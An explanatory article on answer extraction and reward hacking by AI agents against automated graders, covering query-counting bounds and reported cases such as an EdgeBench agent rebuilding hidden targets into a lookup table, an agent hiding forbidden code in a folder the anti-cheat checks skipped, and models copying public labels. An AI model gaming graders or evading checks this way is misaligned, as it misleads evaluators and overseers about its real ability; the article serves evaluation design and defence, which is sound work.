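# How AI agents extract hidden answers from automated graders, and how to limit it

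## How repeated grading can give away a hidden answer

An automated grader is a program or an AI model that gives an agent's work a verdict or a score. The agent is a language model that works in a loop, using a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action. Most graders compare the work with a hidden target, which is material the agent should not see, such as reference answers, labels, test cases or a marking scheme. If the agent can submit work to the same grader many times, each reply can reveal a little about the target. With enough replies, the agent can reconstruct the target and submit it as its own work, and the score then no longer measures the skill the evaluator wanted to test.

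### Why agents get repeated access to graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human ones. A code-based grader might match a string or run a test suite, while a model-based grader is typically a language model that applies a rubric. A submission is whatever the agent sends in one round, such as a number, a file of predictions or a program. Feedback is everything the agent can observe in reply, including the score, error messages, the running time and the type of a crash. Any feedback that the designer did not intend the agent to learn from is a side channel. A query is one submission with its feedback, and the transcript is the full sequence of queries.

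Evaluators often allow many submissions on purpose, because a single attempt can understate what a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 times per run. The grader told models in one condition only that it had received their answer, and in the other whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions with fixed answers, resubmission added 9.3 percentage points without correctness feedback and 25.2 with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, the gains were 12.7 and 16.0 points, respectively.

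Other evaluations make resubmission part of the task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) adds an instruction to MLS-Bench's machine-learning problems, telling agents to submit "early and often" to the same pipeline that the final grader uses. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, with a hidden judge that may return pass rates, scores, verdicts on single tests or diagnostics. The reasoning is that engineers and scientists also learn from failed tests and outside reviews, so a benchmark without such feedback cannot measure learning.

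Training gives a model access to the grader on a larger scale. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a grader compares a model's response with a known solution or runs its code against tests, and training then makes accepted responses more likely. The grader's verdicts affect the model even if it never reads them, because training uses them to change its weights. Since the reward depends only on acceptance, a wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a right one.

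In ordinary software work, the grader is usually a test suite. *SpecBench* (2026) observes that coding agents now write more code than any developer can review, so automated tests are the main check. An agent runs the tests, reads what failed, edits the code and runs them again. If the tests are on a server whose files the agent cannot open, each run can still reveal something about what they check.

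### A four-digit code

Suppose a task asks how many defective parts appear in a large archive of inspection records. The grader stores the answer, 4073, as its hidden target. An agent can count the defective parts or ignore the archive and guess.

Guessing is slow when the grader replies only yes or no. There are 10,000 codes from 0000 to 9999, and each rejection rules out only one, so an agent with no clues may need 10,000 submissions and will need about 5,000 on average.

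Now let the grader mark each digit as right or wrong. The agent submits 0000, then 1111, and so on:

| Submission | Positions marked right | Code as known so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | second | ? 0 ? ? |
| 1111 | none | ? 0 ? ? |
| 2222 | none | ? 0 ? ? |
| 3333 | fourth | ? 0 ? 3 |
| 4444 | first | 4 0 ? 3 |
| 5555 | none | 4 0 ? 3 |
| 6666 | none | 4 0 ? 3 |
| 7777 | third | 4 0 7 3 |
| 4073 | all | 4 0 7 3 |

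This code takes nine submissions, and no code takes more than ten. The nine submissions 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888 reveal the digit in every position, because a position where 0 to 8 are all wrong must hold a 9. The tenth submission is the code itself.

Two effects produce the drop from 10,000 to 10. The larger one comes from judging each digit separately. A yes/no reply doesn't reveal that three digits are right when the fourth is wrong, so the agent has to search through combinations, and the possibilities for each position multiply. With a verdict on each digit, they add instead, so an agent that worked on one position at a time would need at most nine submissions for each of the four positions and one more to hand in the result, 37 in all. The second effect is that a submission such as 0000 tests all four positions at once, which reduces 37 to 10. In general, the number of queries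 depends on how many targets are possible and how many different replies the grader can give.

The yes/no figure also assumes that the agent considers every code equally likely. The probability an agent gives each possible hidden target before its first query is its prior, and a sharp prior can make even a yes/no grader cheap to exhaust. If the four digits are a year between 1900 and 2026, then 127 submissions cover every case. A multiple-choice question with five options falls in five. (McFadyen and colleagues left the multiple-choice questions out of Humanity's Last Exam.)

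Some real graders also give separate verdicts on each part of a task. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reproduces grader feedback from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores. The feedback lists the official goal conditions and marks each as satisfied or not satisfied, even when the overall score is zero. In one experimental setting, the researchers withheld this feedback from the agent. An agent that received it could work on each condition separately, much as the guesser works on the digits.

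### Extraction and other ways to cheat

An agent extracts an answer when it infers the hidden target from the grader's feedback and uses it to score instead of solving the task. For example, an agent might submit 0000, 1111 and so on, and work out a four-digit code from the feedback without ever opening the task's archive.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes "solution contamination", where a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring system. Extraction is a kind of cheating with elements of both, because the agent obtains the solution through the scoring system. Unlike in most contamination, though, the information can come entirely from replies the designer meant to send.

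An agent that can read the answer key doesn't need to query the grader. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes a run on a task to recognise old Japanese script in which Claude Opus 4.6 read the public evaluation labels and converted them into its predictions. The run scored 1.00 on the public evaluation and 0.00 on the private one. The key may also be on the web. Hamin and Edelman found models that searched for the answers to security challenges, and others that fetched a newer version of the software they were supposed to repair.

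An agent that edits the tests changes the grader and may learn nothing about the target. For example, Hamin and Edelman describe a model that commented out the assertions, the lines in a test that check a result. An agent that persuades a judge influences the judgement without changing the target or the grader's code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts an early case with a human judge, in which a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that the observer believed the claw had grasped it. An agent can do the same in text by writing a submission that persuades a language-model judge to give the same poor work a higher mark.

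The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal information about a hidden test suite. This is closer to extraction, because the model used the submissions themselves to get the information. On another task, it pulled out hidden source code detailing the expected answer, which is reading the answer key rather than extraction.

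The distinction matters mostly because each problem needs a different fix. Moving the answers out of reach and cutting off the network guard against an agent reading the answer key. Running the tests from a copy that the agent cannot write to guards against it editing them. *EdgeBench* does much of this by keeping the hidden material in a separate container that the agent never enters. None of these measures removes the information in the judge's replies, so extraction remains possible as long as those replies are informative.

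### Honest debugging and the fresh-target test

An agent that debugs honestly also submits work, reads what failed and revises its next submission. Using feedback therefore doesn't show that an agent is extracting the hidden answer, and making many queries is only weak evidence of it. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, agents are meant to learn from feedback. The agent failed each of ten tasks at the first attempt and eventually passed them all, after a median of 34.5 graded sessions and in one case 132, while the hidden strategy stayed sealed.

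Agents that can score their work against a reference answer don't necessarily use the scores to extract it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that scored their current submission against the reference solution whenever they called it. Scores rose on all four scientific tasks. The researchers then checked every run for hill-climbing, which means using the tool to search for the correct answer. They found it in 4.4% of runs, and excluding those runs barely changed the results. Most of these agents therefore seem to have used the tool to check their work. However, the runs lasted at most 20 minutes, and an agent given a day might behave differently.

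When a model learns that its answer to an exam question is wrong, it may rethink the problem or just try its second guess. In some results, the two effects can't be separated. The 25.2-point gain that McFadyen and colleagues measured on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes from both.

The fresh-target test offers a way to draw the line. A fresh target is a new hidden target drawn from the same source after the agent has finished. The test asks whether the agent's method would score as well on it. Write *s(m, t)* for the score of the finished method *m* on the original target *t*, and *t′* for a fresh target. The quantity of interest is then

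*s(m, t)* − average of *s(m, t′)* over fresh targets.

A large gap means the score depended on this particular target. The agent may not send any new queries, since submitting 0000, 1111 and so on would crack a fresh code as easily as the old one. The input also has to change along with the answer. In the counting task, the fresh target comes with a new archive, on which a counting script still works but the stored number 4073 almost certainly fails.

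The test concerns the score, not the agent's motives. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same position on cheating in general, holding that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on what the model understood. Exposing a grader's errors also requires outside information about correctness, because more verdicts from the same grader cannot reveal them. Moya and colleagues prove that a training record containing only one grader's verdicts looks statistically the same whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong.

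A held-out test gives no feedback during the work and counts only towards the final score. *SpecBench* measures gaming by the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The published method most similar to the fresh-target test is probably the one in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks show a model some trains labelled eastbound or westbound and ask for the rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a grader that checked only the labels accepted the list. The researchers then renamed the trains and graded the same output again, so that a list of names would fail but a real rule would still pass. Renaming is a weaker check than drawing new trains, because a rule that happens to fit only the original trains would still pass after renaming but could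 fail on new ones.

Four cases show what the test can and cannot settle.

A lookup table is a submission that stores the answer to each case instead of computing it with a general method. It fails clearly on new cases because it has no entries for them. In *EdgeBench*, one agent built such a table for a fluid-dynamics task after more than 400 submissions.

Tuning a threshold against a grader can both improve a program and extract part of the hidden answer. For example, a program might flag a payment as fraudulent when its risk score exceeds 0.50, and get 88% of the hidden labels right. The agent tries twenty cutoffs against the grader and keeps 0.43, which gets 92%. If the new cutoff gets 90% on fresh payments and the old one still gets 88%, then half of the four-point gain was real, because the lower cutoff suits this kind of payment. The other half came from fitting chance features of the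 hidden sample, so 92% is too high an estimate of the program's accuracy even though the run was only partly extraction.

A program with a repaired bug normally passes fresh tests too. Say a program that reads dates crashes on 29 February, the feedback reveals the crash, and the agent corrects the leap-year rule. The agent has learned that one of the hidden tests contains a leap day, but the correction also works for leap days in any fresh set. If the agent had only stored the expected output for that one date, the code would still fail on other leap days. An honest repair can also fail, for instance if the new rule wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, which means scoring well by unintended means. Its monitor looks in the code for values copied from the tests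 or for hardcoded return values. A lower score on fresh targets shows that the original score was too high, but finding out why requires examining the submission or the transcript.

The test does not apply where only one target is possible. For example, there are 1,229 prime numbers below 10,000, and redrawing the target cannot change that count, so an agent that extracted the number would score just as well the second time. The evaluator could ask about the primes below 20,000 instead, but that is a new question, and an agent that submitted only a number has provided no method to run on it.

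In such cases, the only remaining evidence is the record of how the agent reached the answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) checks this record for security challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string, and credits a string only if the trace contains evidence of an executed attack. This lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6%. The check is hard to simplify. A keyword detector applied to the command that first produced the string flagged 28.2% of the properly supported recoveries and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command can be legitimate analysis or a way of exposing the answer, depending on what came before it.

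## Cases in which agents extracted or tuned to hidden targets

An appendix to *EdgeBench* gives the fullest public account of agents exploiting repeated scoring. While building the benchmark, its developers searched agents' transcripts for strategies that raised the score without the skill the task should require. Three of the cases they describe depend on how the judge scored successive submissions.

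| Task | What the agent exploited | Submissions | Score reached | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the flow behind a cylinder | An absolute error reported for each hidden case | More than 400 | 1.000 | 0.165, the best submission with a physics model |
| Make a simulated robot walk | One test episode, reused every time | Not reported | 301.5 | About 12, the average over 100 episodes |
| Play the dungeon game NetHack | Chance variation between evaluations | 311 | 1,501 | 484, the mean over all submissions |

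The scales differ between tasks, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The agents also did different things, and only the cylinder case is clearly extraction.

### A flow rebuilt from error scores

The agent had to write a program that computes how a fluid flows past a cylinder, using the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The fluid leaves a wake behind the cylinder, which may be steady or may break up into a trail of vortices, depending largely on the Reynolds number, a ratio of the fluid's inertia to its viscosity. According to *EdgeBench*'s design notes, the judge runs the program on Reynolds numbers and domain shapes that the agent has not seen, then scores the velocity field, the pressure field and the predicted type of flow.

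During development, the judge also reported the absolute error on each case. This is the distance between the submitted value and the hidden one, so each reply gave the agent an equation with the hidden value as its unknown. The agent collected these equations over more than 400 submissions, solved them for the targets and stored the results in a lookup table. Its score was six times the best honest score from working on the physics.

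It's hard to say whether 400 submissions is a lot for this, because the design notes don't include how many numbers the judge compared in each case. A velocity field has a value at every point of a region, so the judge could have compared thousands of numbers per case or only a handful. The notes also describe the published task, which the developers may have changed after the incident. If each reply contained one error value per case, 400 replies would normally determine at most about 400 independent numbers per case, unless the agent already knew something about the flow. That suggests the cases were fairly small.

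The number of hidden cases probably mattered much less. If each submission returned a separate error for every case, the agent could work on all of them in parallel, much as guessing 0000 tests all four positions of a four-digit code at once. More cases would then have required almost no extra submissions.

Time was probably not a serious obstacle either, since published runs last at least 12 hours, enough for 400 submissions at one every 108 seconds.

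### A robot tuned to one course

In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses uneven ground, and the Hardcore variant adds obstacles. The agent submits a policy, a program that picks the robot's next movement from its sensor readings. The development judge scored every submission on a single episode with a single random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so episodes with the same seed have the same terrain.

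Agents could work this out and optimise for that one episode. In the Hardcore variant, one policy earned a return (the total reward for an episode) of 301.5 on the judge's seed, but averaged about 12 in a local evaluation of 100 episodes. Those 100 episodes are fresh targets, so the gap defined in the previous section is about 290 points, which means nearly all of the policy's apparent skill was specific to one course.

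Unlike the cylinder agent's table of stored answers, the submission was a working controller that got the robot across the terrain it was tuned for. The agent may never have written down where the obstacles were, because a search that keeps the best-scoring policy will fit the policy to them anyway. Tuning is harder to spot than a lookup table because the code looks like an ordinary solution, and the evidence is its poor performance in conditions it wasn't tuned for.

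Counting submissions could also understate this kind of tuning, because an agent that has identified the seed can recreate the judge's episode on its own machine and practise there without sending more queries. In another run on the same task, the agent searched for a small hand-written controller, using the judge's scoring formula directly as the objective. The developers later switched to several hidden seeds.

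### Why the NetHack score was luck

The agent had to write a program that plays NetHack, a game that generates its dungeons at random. The agent removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results would make a very good one more likely. *EdgeBench* tracks the best score so far, so the agent keeps a lucky score even if its other evaluations go badly.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a program has a 1 in 311 chance of scoring 1,500 in any one evaluation. The chance that it does so at least once in 311 submissions is

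1 − (310/311)³¹¹ ≈ 0.63.

So a program that almost never plays this well is more likely than not to have such a score on its record. The agent needs no information about the dungeons to get there. If every evaluation generates new ones, there is also no lasting target for it to learn. (The mean of 484 is only a rough guide to the program's ability, since it includes earlier and possibly weaker versions.)

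Scoring the same submission again shows whether its score came from luck or extraction. The cylinder agent's lookup table would again score 1.000 on the same cases, and the walking policy would again earn 301.5 on the same seed, because both contain information about those targets. The NetHack program would most likely drop back towards its average. Testing on a fresh target would probably lower all three scores, so that test alone cannot show whether a submission was lucky or tuned.

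Averaging several evaluations of the final submission corrects for luck, but not for a lookup table if each evaluation uses the same hidden cases.

### Submissions built to expose hidden tests

The cylinder agent used only replies that the judge was designed to send. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get more out of the grader than its intended replies by building exploits into its submissions. METR doesn't report how many submissions there were, how much they revealed about the hidden tests, or what the model scored. Its account is good evidence that a current model will attempt this, but it doesn't show how many queries it takes.

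The evaluation does show how much cheating can distort a headline result. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task forbids. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

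| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 20, although they describe the same model on the same tasks. Each also rests on an assumption that is hard to defend. Counting an exploit as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but an attempt that ended in cheating can't show that. Counting it as a success assumes that getting the answer is the same as doing the work.

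Discarding the attempts removes data unevenly, even though it looks more neutral. METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

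The estimates reflect every kind of cheating METR detected, so they don't isolate the effect of extraction. OpenAI also had to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Agents can also fit their work to hidden tests without exposing them. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to build a software library. When the agents got feedback from the hidden test suite as they worked, they passed by writing a throwaway demo that copied the state the tests checked, and left the library unused or missing. The researchers found this by auditing the delivered code, because the score did not show the problem.

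Removing the test suite did not solve the problem, because agents without it built too little of the library. Withholding feedback to prevent tuning may therefore produce honest but worse work.

### The 80% figure from MirrorCode

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains one of the highest published cheating rates. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, according to Rogero's quotation from the full report. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code.

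This figure can't be treated as an extraction rate, because neither Rogero nor 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), which also quotes it, says how many of the attempts used the grader's feedback. Most of the methods they describe don't require the agent to infer anything from the grader's verdicts. For example, Rogero mentions elaborate attempts to steal the grading rubric from the testing software, and 80,000 Hours describes an agent that had to recreate a program and instead tried to make its version run the original in the background.

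MirrorCode also makes it harder to distinguish querying from cheating, because agents are allowed to run the original program as often as they want and study its output to learn what to build. It is cheating if the finished submission calls the original program. The current design blocks this by scoring submissions in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original.

The 80% figure includes failed attempts and comes from unusually hard tasks. 80,000 Hours notes that companies report much lower rates for their own models, and attributes the difference to task difficulty, saying that cheating is this common only when tasks are very difficult or impossible. The cylinder task is consistent with this, since its best honest submission scored 0.165. Agents may also be most likely to extract answers when honest work scores poorly, though nobody has tested this directly.

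### Cases where the answer was already within reach

*Chasing the Public Score* studies agents that could read the labels directly, without having to extract them. Each of its 34 machine-learning tasks has a public evaluation file that includes the labels, and a private set that the agent never sees. After each round, the user reports the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen models attempted every task three times. Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) used the public labels as a shortcut to a higher score. This happened on all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 models.

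A smaller preliminary experiment shows that the answers came from the file, not from the feedback. Agents had to predict a binary label from census data, with 200 public cases and 200 private ones. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public cases but averaged about 81% on the private ones. GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels in round 1.4 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6. One or two accuracy scores are not enough to identify 200 labels, so GPT-5.4 must have taken them from the file.

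In the main study, agents copied the labels into their predictions in 52.6% of the exploitative rounds and trained a model on them in 47.0%, with some overlap. GPT models mostly copied the labels, and Claude models mostly trained on them. Copying produces a lookup table, while training on the evaluation labels produces a real model fitted to the cases it will be judged on, which is more like tuning the walking robot. In a further 9.6% of exploitative rounds, the agent tuned its model's settings on the evaluation set, much as in the fraud threshold example in the previous section.

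The gap between public and private scores is a poor guide to how blatant the cheating was. The gap was about 19 points in the census experiment, where the agents exploited the labels in every run, and 100 points in the run on old Japanese script. The difference probably comes from how submissions handle cases they can't look up. A script that copies the public labels but fits an ordinary model for everything else will still get a respectable private score.

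The same study found that explicit instructions against exploitation cut the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%. Stronger pressure from the user brought the first exploit forward, on average, from round 19.67 to round 4.08. I don't expect instructions to have as large an effect in every setting.

In tests that METR ran in 2025, which Rogero reproduces, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was also 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended.

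Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran agents on 100 tasks drawn from published science and describe two runs they judged invalid. In one, the agent had to learn from training data how to solve a family of equations. The task's README file stated the exact solution to one of them, sin(πx), so the agent submitted that formula and got almost no error without reading the data.

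In the other run, the task was to search for the variant of a quantum error-correcting code with the fewest errors. The agent submitted a program that ran the search only if a certain setting was switched on. The grader never switched it on, so the program returned a stored answer. That answer appears to have come from a genuine search in an earlier session, so the agent may well have done the work.

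In a last case from *EdgeBench*, a task called autolifter, the agent found that the anti-cheating checks skipped one folder, and it moved a forbidden implementation there. It solved 82 of 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended route scored 0.121. These scores are close to the cylinder agent's 1.000 and 0.165. Only the transcripts show that the cylinder agent reconstructed its answers from feedback, while the autolifter agent got past a file check.

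### How common extraction is

None of these sources gives a rate of extraction across tasks, and the rates they do give mostly measure other things. The 30% in *Chasing the Public Score* is for using labels that were in plain view, and the 80% from MirrorCode covers attempts at cheating of any kind. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful solutions were retrieved rather than derived. The closest figure is probably the 4.4% of runs in which Wiedmann and colleagues found hill-climbing, but those runs were short and covered few tasks.

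*EdgeBench*'s incidents can't fill this gap. The developers call them development diagnostics, and they revised or excluded the affected tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence about the benchmark's published scores. The incidents came from task construction and from adversarial stress tests, but the developers don't identify the source of each one in the appendix. The source matters because an agent that finds an exploit during ordinary work is more worrying than one set up to look for it. The developers also don't name the models or say how many transcripts they read.

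The known cases are probably the ones that were easy to notice. A perfect score on a task where the best physics model gets 0.165 gives people a reason to read the transcript. If the agent had used the error reports more sparingly and stopped at 0.25, it would have appeared to have a slightly better physics model.

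## How many queries it takes to identify a hidden answer

The number of queries an agent needs depends on what the grader replies. The agent in the cylinder case sent more than 400 submissions, while a four-digit code takes at most ten if the grader gives a verdict on each digit. Counting the possible transcripts gives a minimum for any grader. If there are fewer possible transcripts than possible targets, the agent can't tell all the targets apart, however well it chooses its submissions.

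### The counting bound

Suppose each reply has *m* possible values, and the agent sends *k* queries, choosing each submission after reading the earlier replies. The first reply can take *m* values, the second can take *m* values after each of those, and so on. That makes at most *m*ᵏ different sequences of replies. Write *p* for the prior probability of the likeliest target. Then

chance of naming the target ≤ *m*ᵏ × *p*.

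The proof starts with an agent that makes no random choices, so the replies determine everything it does, including the target it names at the end. For any sequence of replies, the chance that the sequence occurs and the agent's answer is right can't exceed the prior probability of that answer, which is at most *p*. There are at most *m*ᵏ sequences, so adding up these chances gives the bound. An agent that makes random choices does no better, because the bound holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore for the average over them. The argument also covers a grader that replies at random.

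A 40-bit hidden answer has 2⁴⁰ possible values (about 1.1 trillion). If all are equally likely and the grader replies only yes or no, the agent's chance of identifying the answer is at most one in a million after 20 queries and at most 1 in 1,024 after 30. It needs at least 40 queries to be certain.

A score between 0.000 and 1.000 has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits. With three such scores, the agent has at most a 1 in 1,096 chance of identifying the hidden answer. Each extra score multiplies that limit by 1,001, so a fourth raises it to 91%. Certainty takes at least five scores.

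If the grader returns a separate verdict on each of 84 tests, the number of hidden cases in *EdgeBench*'s autolifter task, there are 2⁸⁴ possible replies. The bound then allows an agent to identify a 40-bit target with a single query, but doesn't guarantee that one is enough. Tests often fail together (a program that crashes on loading fails all 84), so the grader has far fewer replies in practice. If the agent sees only the number of tests passed, there are 85 possible replies, and it needs at least seven queries to identify the same target.

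*m* has to count every reply the agent can tell apart, including through side channels such as running time. If the agent can sort a yes/no grader's running time into eight bands, *m* is 16, not two, and the minimum for a 40-bit target falls from 40 queries to ten. Cryptographers have the same problem with devices whose running time depends on a secret key. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) derives limits on how much of the key an attacker can learn from timing when the device uses blinding, the standard countermeasure.

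### What the agent already knows

Agents usually start with some idea of which targets are more likely. An agent counting defective parts might inspect a sample and conclude that the total is between 3,500 and 4,499. That leaves 1,000 candidates, or about 10 bits, however wide the original range was. If the candidates are equally likely and the grader replies "too high" or "too low", ten queries are enough to find the total.

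In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) measures an attacker's initial uncertainty about a secret by its min-entropy, log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The leakage is how much the min-entropy falls once the attacker has seen the output. By the counting bound, *k* queries leak at most *k* × log₂ *m* bits.

Smith illustrates this with an election in which each of six voters is equally likely to choose either candidate. Publishing the tally raises the chance of guessing all six votes from 1/64 to 7/64, because the tally has seven possible values. The same arithmetic applies to a grader that reports how many of six yes/no answers are right.

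Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, is roughly the average number of bits needed to transmit the secret, and it can understate a serious leak. Smith compares a program that prints the whole secret one time in eight, and otherwise reveals almost nothing, with a program that always prints the last few bits. For a 40-bit secret, the first program leaks about 5.2 bits by Shannon's measure, and the second leaks 6 if it prints the last six bits. Yet an observer of the first program can name the secret at least one time in eight, while an observer of the second has only a 1 in 17 billion chance. An average over all of a grader's replies would similarly understate the leak if the grader sometimes prints the expected answer in an error message.

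With a prior, the bound also shows that one or two accuracy scores are far too few to identify the 200 public labels in the census experiment from *Chasing the Public Score*. Suppose an honest model gets each label right 81% of the time, as on the private cases, independently of the others. The most likely full set of labels then has probability 0.81²⁰⁰, which gives 61 bits of min-entropy instead of the 200 bits under a uniform prior. An accuracy score on 200 cases has 201 possible values, so an agent would need at least eight scores to be sure of every label. After two scores, its chance of getting them all right would be at most about 1 in 50 trillion.

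### Why plain guessing is so slow

The bound is a minimum, and many graders require far more queries. An agent can get closer to that minimum if its submissions divide the remaining candidates more evenly.

*An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) models an attack as a series of queries. Each query divides the possible keys into blocks, and the reply reveals which block contains the correct key. The attacker chooses the next query based on that block, so a strategy forms a tree. Köpf and Basin measure a system's resistance by the uncertainty that remains after *n* steps of the attacker's best strategy.

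In a small example, the key is a number from 1 to 4, and the attacker may ask only three questions: whether the key is 1, whether it is 1 or 2, and whether it is 4. An attacker who starts with "1 or 2?" can identify any key in two queries. This is the minimum, because one yes-or-no answer can distinguish at most two keys, and two answers can distinguish at most 2² = 4. Without that question, the attacker could never tell key 2 from key 3, because the answer to both remaining questions is "no" for either key.

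The number of queries can also depend heavily on whether the agent sees each reply before choosing its next submission. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* gives the example of *N* envelopes, one of which holds a secret bit while each of the others holds a note saying where it is. Someone who can read the first note before choosing the next envelope needs to open at most two, but someone who must choose all the envelopes in advance may need to open *N* − 1. For an agent, the note could be an error message that names the file or test to look at next. For some other targets, the agent doesn't need to see replies along the way. If the grader marks each digit of a four-digit code right or wrong, submitting 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888 reveals the code even if all the replies arrive at the end.

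Guessing one candidate at a time divides the candidates as unevenly as possible. Smith contrasts a password check with a comparison such as "is the number larger than this?". Each has two possible replies and leaks 1 bit of min-entropy when used once. But *k* password guesses can sort the candidates into only *k* + 1 groups, while *k* well-chosen comparisons can sort them into 2ᵏ. Shannon's average does show this difference. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) puts the leak from one check of a random 64-bit password at about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, or 1 bit if the attacker already thinks the guess has an even chance of being right.

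*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that an agent that can only guess needs 2ⁿ − 1 guesses in the worst case to identify a hidden string of *n* bits. The worst case is a grader that hasn't chosen a string in advance and keeps a list of those still possible. It answers "wrong" to every guess and crosses that string off. Its answers are consistent with every string still on the list, so the agent can't be certain until only one is left.

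For 40 bits, that is 1.1 trillion guesses, or about 35,000 years at one per second. After 20 guesses, the agent's chance of naming the string is about 1 in 52 billion, although the counting bound allows one in a million. A grader that replies only right or wrong is therefore much safer than the bound alone would imply, as long as the agent has no good way to rule out candidates first.

### Graders that return a failing case

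A test suite often shows the agent an input on which its program failed. Such an input is a counterexample in Angluin's framework, and it can replace a very large number of guesses.

In the halving algorithm, the agent lists every rule that the hidden target could be, then submits a program that decides each case by a majority vote of the listed rules. If the program is wrong, the grader returns a counterexample, which is a case the program misjudged. At least half the rules voted for the wrong answer, so the agent can remove them from the list. Starting with *N* rules, the agent needs at most log₂ *N* failed submissions to leave only one. Angluin traces the result to work by Barzdin and Freivald in 1972.

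For example, suppose a hidden rule accepts a part if its width is below some whole number of millimetres between 1 and 1,000. The agent submits a program that uses the middle cutoff, 500. If the grader returns a 300 mm part that the program wrongly accepted, the true cutoff is at most 300, and the agent next tries the middle of the remaining range. After at most nine failures, only one possible cutoff remains.

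The method requires a list of candidates and a way to take their vote. With 2⁴⁰ candidates, the agent needs 40 submissions, but it would have to apply about a trillion rules to each case it judges. Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list is infeasible in most domains.

An agent can identify some kinds of rules with relatively few queries. Suppose the target accepts a case only if it meets every condition in a hidden set, where each condition concerns one of 40 yes/no properties. The agent starts with a program that imposes every possible condition, including contradictory ones, and so rejects everything. Each time the grader returns a case that the program wrongly rejected, the agent drops the conditions that the case fails. This takes at most 81 queries, by Angluin's result.

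If the grader replies only "wrong" and withholds the failing case, the same problem can take 2⁴⁰ − 1 queries. The hardest rules accept exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of properties, and each "wrong" rules out at most one of these rules. If the grader shows a failing case, the agent can identify such a rule with one query by submitting a program that rejects everything, because the only possible failing case is the accepted combination.

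### Counting right answers

A grader that reports only how many labels are right seems to reveal much less, since it never shows which ones are wrong. Mathematicians have studied this as the coin-weighing problem, in which the goal is to find the counterfeit coins in a collection by weighing groups of coins on a spring scale. Each group's total weight shows how many of its coins are counterfeit, but not which ones.

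An agent can work out a hidden answer by querying overlapping groups. Suppose any of four parts may be defective, and the grader reports how many of the parts an agent flags are defective. The agent flags parts 1, 2 and 4 and gets a count of 2, then flags 1, 3 and 4 and gets 3, then flags 2, 3 and 4 and gets 2.

The three counts together include part 4 three times and every other part twice. Their sum, 7, is odd, so part 4 must be defective. Subtracting part 4 from each count leaves one defect between parts 1 and 2, two between parts 1 and 3, and one between parts 2 and 3. Parts 1 and 3 are therefore defective and part 2 is not. These three queries identify all four labels for any pattern of defects.

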